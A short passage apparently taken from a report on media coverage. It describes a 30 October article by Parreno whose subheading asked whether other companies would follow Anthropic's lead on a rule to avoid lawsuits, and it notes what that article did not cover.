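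In a slightly sarcastic subheading on 30 October, Parreno asked whether everyone else would follow Anthropic's lead to avoid lawsuits. The article names no company that had adopted a similar rule, and it was published too early to cover what competitors did in November.
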